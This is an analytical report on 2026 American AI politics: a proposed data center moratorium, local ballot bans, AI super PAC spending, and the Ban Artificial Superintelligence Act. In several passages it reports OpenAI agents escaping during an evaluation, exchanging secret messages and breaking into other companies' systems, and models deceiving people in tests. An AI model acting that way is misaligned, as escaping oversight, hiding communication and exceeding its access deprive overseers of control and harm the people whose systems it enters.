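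For people who fear catastrophe, federal approval is the important part. It goes well beyond California's SB 53, which lets a company release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own published plan. But Sanders did not define "safe" or "effective." The phrase echoes American drug law, which requires a company to show that a medicine works for a particular medical condition. A general-purpose model treats no such condition, and the bill specifies neither a test nor an agency to run it. A law requiring months of testing for loss of control would satisfy the bill, but arguably so would one requiring only a short form. The review would also come just before release, whereas the OpenAI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during an evaluation. And a later Congress could repeal the ban without meeting any of the bill's requirements.

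A ban could lead companies to build abroad instead, which the bill's export clause is meant to prevent. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the ban at home. Probably no country has such laws, so at first the clause would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. The chip bills in the 2026 defense package target adversaries, while this clause would also apply to allies with weak rules. That makes it hard for nationalists to support, but it also gives governments that want American chips a reason to adopt safety rules.

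The clause couldn't stop data centers that run on Huawei's chips. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls the clause a stopgap at best and notes that the bill does not discuss how to reach an international treaty.

### How the two sponsors presented it

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders attacked "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" for making decisions that would reshape "the future of humanity." He also combined anger at Big Tech with fear of AI in the bill's opening findings, which list Elon Musk's net worth of $826.6 billion next to Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon."

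Ocasio-Cortez talked about immigration agents using AI for surveillance, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. She mentioned "existential harm," but as harm to society rather than extinction. When she introduced the House version in June, the summary in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) referred to "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's summary had "the future of humanity." The legal text did not change, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still refers to the future of humanity.

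Transformer concluded that traditional safety concerns are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. It cited the writer Anton Leicht, who argues that environmental and labor groups will prevail whenever the coalition has to choose between its members' goals, because they have larger lobbies and more voters behind them.

There is other evidence of strain. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. In a North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger Sanders had endorsed. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, as saying that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Some of them think AI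 companies exaggerate what the technology can do, so warnings about superintelligence sound to them like advertising.

The same article makes the best case for the bill, arguing that a ban would give every member of the coalition something to bargain with. Residents would get an immediate pause in construction, and safety advocates could refuse to lift it until Congress required testing. But a company that wants to build again will look for the least burdensome concession that splits its opponents, and paying for its own power lines is far less burdensome than submitting every model for approval. Microsoft and other large companies have already promised not to pass their electricity costs on to households. Voters may be willing to trade too, since support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% in the AI Policy Institute's survey when regulated data centers were the alternative.

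The House bill gained nine Democratic cosponsors and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is still pending, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442*. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said in June that he favored a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). His support matters more now that Democrats are about to control the House, though Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill.

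### Maine's veto and the local bans

Local opponents have stopped some data centers without a national law. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, some after two in the morning, and almost two-thirds mentioned water, a worry that is mostly mistaken according to Understanding AI. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Understanding AI also cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 25 projects, representing more than $50 billion in spending, that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition.

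Maine came closest to a statewide ban. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied where such centers should go. The bill's stated aims were to protect ratepayers, the power grid and the environment, and to keep development in suitable places, and it did not mention the safety of AI models.

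Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, although she agreed that a pause was appropriate. She wrote in her veto letter that she would have signed it if legislators had exempted a $550 million project in Jay, a town that wanted the jobs (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The project, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023, promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The House voted 72 to 65 to override her, well short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills did sign a separate law that denies data centers certain business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

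After Maine's veto, campaigners turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. South Dakota passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban data centers.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 measures in November, 21 of them in Ohio. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Defiance, Sunbury and two others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere were weaker. Several in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, and one in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, though Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two losses for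 data center opponents.

Measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, so these results do not mean that 40 of 41 American towns would vote the same way. National opinion is less lopsided. In early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

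Voters' reasons were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. The anti-Big-Tech frame also appears on the right. TheBlaze's *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections* urged the party to defend "land sovereignty" against the companies.

### Whether a local ban reduces catastrophic risk

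A data center ban does not require anyone to test a model, so it could reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly, by slowing the growth of computing power so that developers train the most capable models later.

Data center bans reduce total construction only if land and permits are what limit it. Suppose developers have enough chips and transformers for ten new data centers and have proposed fifteen. If towns block five, developers still build ten, and the total falls only when a sixth town refuses. Developers may well have had spare proposals in 2026, since Bloomberg reported that almost half of the year's American projects would probably face delay or cancellation, partly because of shortages of electrical equipment. But each new ban leaves fewer spare proposals, and the 25-megawatt limits in Ohio apply to the large sites that matter most for training.

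Sometimes a developer moves the project elsewhere. After one withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. If companies go abroad, as OpenAI has with a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, that could be worse for safety, because the chips would be under a government that American voters can't influence. Local bans don't include export restrictions to discourage this.

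The national moratorium would be much more certain to slow construction, but it would also favor the companies that already own the most computing power. A start-up renting chips would face a fixed supply and rising prices, while Google could keep using the chips it had. An anti-Big-Tech law could therefore leave the largest technology companies further ahead of smaller rivals. Someone who fears catastrophe might accept this, since fewer companies would be able to build dangerous systems.

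Local victories may not help build an AI safety movement either. Understanding AI points out that people who stop a data center in their own neighborhood may lose interest in AI afterwards, and that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition.

### Four committees and their money

Super PACs spent $72.3 million on AI in the 2026 elections, according to Gage, who used election filings up to November 6. Committees that opposed most regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that favored it spent $44.4 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Gage, Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes four main groups.

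| Group | Main funders | Message | Money on record | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | AI brings abundance, and one federal law should replace state rules | $28.4 million spent by mid-October; over $20 million unspent | Lost its three competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Developers of the most advanced AI need binding rules, and both parties should back them | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit arm | Democrats won; most Republicans lost |
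| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | AI-industry money should be toxic for politicians | $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates backed by Leading the Future | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Democrats should stand up to the AI industry | $4 million announced in October | All six targets lost |

The two populist groups had 11 targets between them but opposed ten people, because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Their known spending was about $5 million, so most of the $44.4 million must have come from Public First and its allies. The people who fear catastrophe were paying for most of the campaign against the industry, even if the populists' advertisements were not about catastrophe.

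Much of the money went to primaries. The Intercept calculated that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the analysis). Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost his race for Congress to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

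AI super PACs' largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### The message and the wave

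Andrews might have won anyway. Democrats gained seven Senate seats and control of the House, according to projections in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* that exit polls found voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Nine of the populist groups' ten targets were Republicans, so the groups might have had the same record with advertisements about something else.

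One Florida race is a small test of whether Public First's support could outweigh the Democratic wave. Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, so the result followed party. Public First's one notable Republican winner, Pete Ricketts, sponsored the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and ran in heavily Republican Nebraska.

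Two results had nothing to do with the wave. Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat the populist groups targeted, lost his seat in Los Angeles, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in safely Democratic San Francisco. The money may have contributed to both results, but Wiener had been a well-known local politician for years.

Many Democratic winners had attacked data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions on them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by five points. But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers did worse than other Democrats. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data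 centers, so the issue no longer set the parties apart. Democrats may also have used the message most in the hardest races, which would make it look less effective than it was.

Politicians in both parties, including Republican candidates, backed away from data centers while Trump kept defending them as critical to beating China, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. The nationalist argument did little to win the industry support from people who expected to live next to the buildings.

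A few candidates talked directly about AI catastrophe. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called superintelligent AI "the existential crisis of our time" three weeks before the vote. His victory shows that a candidate can say this and still win a swing state in a very good year for his party, but not that saying it gained him votes.

### What the exit poll asked

After the election, campaigners often cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as crucial or major in deciding how they voted. Reason describes the question as being about "AI data centers." Under either wording, voters worried about their electric bills, voters worried about human extinction, and construction workers who wanted more data centers would all have given the same answer.

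The question also let people call any number of issues major. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% chose AI data centers as the single most important issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose artificial intelligence as their top issue and 29% chose the cost of living. Polls about China show the same gap between ratings and forced choices. Data centers may still have mattered more than the 3% suggests, because some people who named the cost of living were probably thinking of their electric bills.

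In a separate exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, battleground voters gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Since voters preferred Democrats on nearly everything, the figure by itself doesn't show that data centers won Democrats any votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

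## The left-right campaign to ban superintelligence

A voter could reject a data center in November without having any opinion about superintelligence, but campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have tried to build a coalition around the fear of catastrophe itself. They have recruited people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and two progressives have written a bill. The allies agree about the danger and the companies they blame for it, but disagree about China.

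### From one sentence to 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Its signers want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the signers, who also include Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former military chief Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. The article discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. When the letter had about 50,000 signatures, *AI Safety Newsletter 65* from the Center for AI Safety, another campaign group, called the signers the broadest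 group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

The Statement could attract so many people partly because it doesn't define superintelligence, provide for enforcement or mention other countries. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the Statement to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly leading to superintelligence. He thought people could agree on that without choosing a particular policy.

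The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, after a January meeting in New Orleans. According to its website (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026), 908 people and 313 organizations have signed. Its 33 principles fall under five headings, and the seven under "Keeping Humans in Charge" are close to what the safety movement wants. They repeat the Statement's prohibition, require an off switch for powerful systems, and call for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control.

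The other 26 principles cover a wide range of complaints about AI companies. The signers oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts, chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, and legal personhood for AI. They want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Benford and Snow's term for this is frame extension, since an organization worried about extinction has widened its message to include family, faith and competition. None of the principles mentions China, chips or treaties.

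Signing was easy because signatories did not have to rank the principles. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) specifies that they agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also endorsed the spirit but added eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and worker training. None of the eight concerns superintelligence or shutting a system down. Nothing in the Declaration suggests that the unions would refuse these policies if Congress offered them without a ban on superintelligence.

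The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, in which people chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the survey, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until developers prove it safe, about as many as wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm (72%) or children protected from manipulative AI (73%). Catastrophic risk did much better here than in Seismic's contest, where it came last. But Seismic asked which message would make people act, and a person can support a ban without acting on it.

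### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to turn the prohibition into law. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He relied heavily on the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer to argue for the ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), he and Casar noted that the agents had sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover the breach.

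The sponsors released the text on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main terms:

- **Ban.** Nobody could build or deploy a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
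- **Pause.** Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
- **Approval.** After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would submit plans before development and get final approval before release.
- **Warning signs.** The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans or modifying their own functions.
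- **Other countries.** The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would face what they call "the corporate death penalty," which normally means that the government dissolves the company.

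Superintelligence is difficult to define. The sponsors' summary of September 3 covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. The summary's wording might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale. According to Stan, the full text is narrower and covers only systems that outperform people in most domains. But the list of warning signs could still cover existing models, because some have deceived people in tests.

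The end of the pause depends on the executive branch staffing a department, so a president who opposed the bill could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or make it nearly meaningless by appointing people who quickly wrote lenient rules. The bill's threshold is a tenth of California's and roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Many developers have passed it since.

Even so, the proposed ban is strictly a safety measure, and its sponsors kept their other aims out of it. Sanders's data center moratorium would have lasted until Congress dealt with jobs and electric bills as well as safety. In June he put the redistribution of AI wealth in a separate bill, which would create a public fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. He still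 attacks "Big Tech oligarchs" in nearly every statement on superintelligence, but in this case he is demanding what people who fear catastrophe would demand themselves.

Some of the companies' own employees also publicly endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before the session ends in January. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control, but Trump could veto it.

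Some safety advocates had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach." Supporters of a ban have made no faster progress in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It is a private member's bill, and those very rarely become law.

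### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, eight days before the text came out, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organized in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and accused both parties of neglecting it. Bannon promised that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

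On China, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips, including smuggled ones, and access to American technology.

| Demand | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Wrote a bill for a permanent ban | Signed the Statement and the Declaration |
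| Stricter rules for American AI companies | A new department that approves models before release | Wants tougher restrictions |
| Stop new data centers | Wrote a national moratorium | Has also campaigned against them |
| Limit chip sales to China | Lists export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence | Wants a complete cutoff |
| Treaty with Beijing | Wants Trump to negotiate one | Wants to cut China off |

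Only the last demand divides Bannon and Sanders completely. Both can support rules for American developers, at least in principle, because those rules don't require Beijing's agreement. They might still disagree over who enforces the rules, since Bannon called in 2017 for the "deconstruction of the administrative state" and Sanders would add a cabinet department.

Sanders and Bannon also both support chip controls, and the chip bills in the annual defense package would do part of what they want. But they want the controls for different reasons, which would matter if anyone proposed lifting them. Sanders could offer China access to chips in return for inspections of its data centers, but Bannon could not, because he wants the cutoff whatever Beijing does. If the Chinese government expected the controls to be permanent, it would gain nothing by signing a treaty to have them lifted.

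The demand for a domestic pause is the most vulnerable to this disagreement. Opponents ask what would stop China from continuing, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders's answer is a treaty, which could make a pause last but requires Beijing's consent. The United States could impose Bannon's cutoff without anyone's consent, but it would only slow China down. Nationalists would consider an American pause that relied on the cutoff safe for as long as the United States kept its lead, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

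The split does not follow party lines exactly. Steinhauser, a longtime Republican strategist, declined to endorse the ban, but on September 2 he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Such a deal requires less of China than a treaty to pause development, and it might appeal to some conservatives who would never accept Sanders's version.

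### Would Beijing negotiate?

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. These warnings could have been made at the Pro-Human Assembly. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

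The party's leading journal probably wouldn't print this if the leadership thought the idea was foolish. The essay therefore weakens one common objection to a treaty, that Chinese officials consider talk of extinction a Western fantasy or a trick to hold China back. In the same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

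But a government can fear losing control of AI without wanting a treaty. Beijing can supervise its own companies more closely without other countries' help, and had already begun to do so. Chinese diplomats also present their country as a champion of global AI governance, so warning of a shared danger helps them whether or not China would accept limits.

In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment required China to admit inspectors or stop training a model. A formal offer to let foreigners check how many chips a Chinese data center contains, and what they are doing, would be much stronger evidence.

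Beijing would also have to decide whether a pause was in its interest. A country that is behind might welcome a halt to its rival's progress, but it might also suspect that the halt would keep it behind for good. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, under which the Americans would have kept what they knew about making atomic bombs.

Nobody can find out whether China would agree to a treaty while the US government isn't asking. Trump rejects global control of AI, and on September 22 he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Chinese officials who favor limits would have trouble arguing for them in response to that. Sanders's treaty needs both governments to change course, and the US government, the one he can influence, has opposed the idea more openly.

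### Whether to build a movement

Safety strategists had been arguing for a year about alliances like the coalition at the Assembly. Leicht argued against them in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, before the Statement came out. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to bring in many people, so organizers will have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and technology companies. He expects those causes to take over in time because they are easier to understand and have obvious demands.

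Leicht argues that safety is easy to push aside because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose. He adds that AI policy has to change as the technology does, but members of a popular movement commit to particular demands and often see a change of plan as betrayal. His example of a demand that would already have become unworkable was a limit on training at around 10²⁵ operations, the number Sanders and Casar put in their bill a year later.

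Leicht also fears that experts will lose credibility because opponents will blame researchers and policy groups for anything protesters do, especially if the same donors fund both. He expects genuine public support to start looking manufactured. He believes senators voted down the ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they thought the opposition was real, and that the ban's supporters would have dismissed that opposition if safety groups had been organizing the populist right beforehand. He prefers groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

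Supporters of a popular movement reply that the quieter approach has already failed. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law, and that its content will depend on which organized groups show up. He thinks safety has no chance against the industry's money "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but would take "side roads" to it through the issues of children and data centers. The article notes that existential risk was already last in Seismic's ranking, so joining other causes could hardly lower its rank.

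They also reverse the argument about credibility, saying experts would earn trust by working openly with people who have other problems with AI and by letting those people do some of the talking. People outside AI safety already distrust the field, partly because its members have worked in private with the companies they warn about. The AI researcher Richard Ngo told an earlier survey that outsiders can't easily distinguish the field's stated motives from a pursuit of power.

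Both sides can cite events from 2026. In April a 20-year-old who had posted on the public forum of the protest group PauseAI allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Leicht had feared exactly this kind of association. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman over a remark about burning down AI laboratories, which he said he regretted. Yet the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains none of the allies' demands about jobs or electricity, and employees of leading laboratories put their names to it. The alliance with Sanders had apparently not replaced the safety agenda or driven away every expert.

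The bill is only one case, and Sanders may have kept it so pure because it had little chance of passing. Allies usually start bargaining over a bill when it is about to become law. The escaped agents and the warnings from executives also made catastrophe much easier to talk about in September than when Leicht wrote, so the movement can't take all the credit.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that climate groups with very different methods can work together because they all want to limit warming. She doubts that groups worried about AI could agree on a single goal. A ban on superintelligence is the best candidate so far, but it would do nothing for a parent worried about chatbots or a musician worried about copyright. PauseAI's American branch welcomes anyone who supports its proposed solution, whatever their reason for worrying,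 and that rule might help.

PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support. That campaign took 20 years to win its first major law and about 30 more to end slavery in most of the British Empire, which is longer than people who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have.

### The objection from the anti-monopoly left

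Some of the harshest critics of the AI companies do not want to join this coalition. On the day of the Assembly, the left-wing magazine The American Prospect published *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, by two of its journalists, Wimbish and Dayen (2026). They describe a "mass panic" that began when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They argue that a panic is the worst time to make policy and that Congress could use existing laws.

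Wimbish and Dayen doubt that the companies want to slow down for safety's sake. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' money very quickly, so a slowdown could ease their finances. Amodei had just proposed that the largest AI companies be allowed to coordinate to moderate their pace, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up a body to write their own standards. To them, this looks like the start of a cartel.

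A company can profit from a warning that is true, as bootleggers profited from a law that Baptists sincerely wanted, so suspicion about motives is reasonable but doesn't show that the warning is false. The evidence of danger also no longer depends on trusting executives, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

The worry about a cartel is stronger. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an exemption for safety would be hard to police, because an agreement to delay dangerous models would also keep prices up. Critics of Big Tech would find it hard to justify supporting such an exemption. Sanders and Casar avoid the problem by having a government department impose the pause. Casar said that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

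Existing law leaves gaps, however. It can punish a company for monopolizing a market or deceiving its customers, but no federal law requires a company to test a frontier model for loss of control before training or releasing it. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who break into computers intentionally, so it is hard to apply when a model breaks in against its developer's instructions. Prosecutors and regulators would mostly have to wait until the damage was done, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

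Like the data center moratorium, the bill could still favor the companies that are already ahead and produce some of the concentration that Wimbish and Dayen fear. Even after the pause, a new competitor would have to satisfy a cabinet department before it could build a large model.
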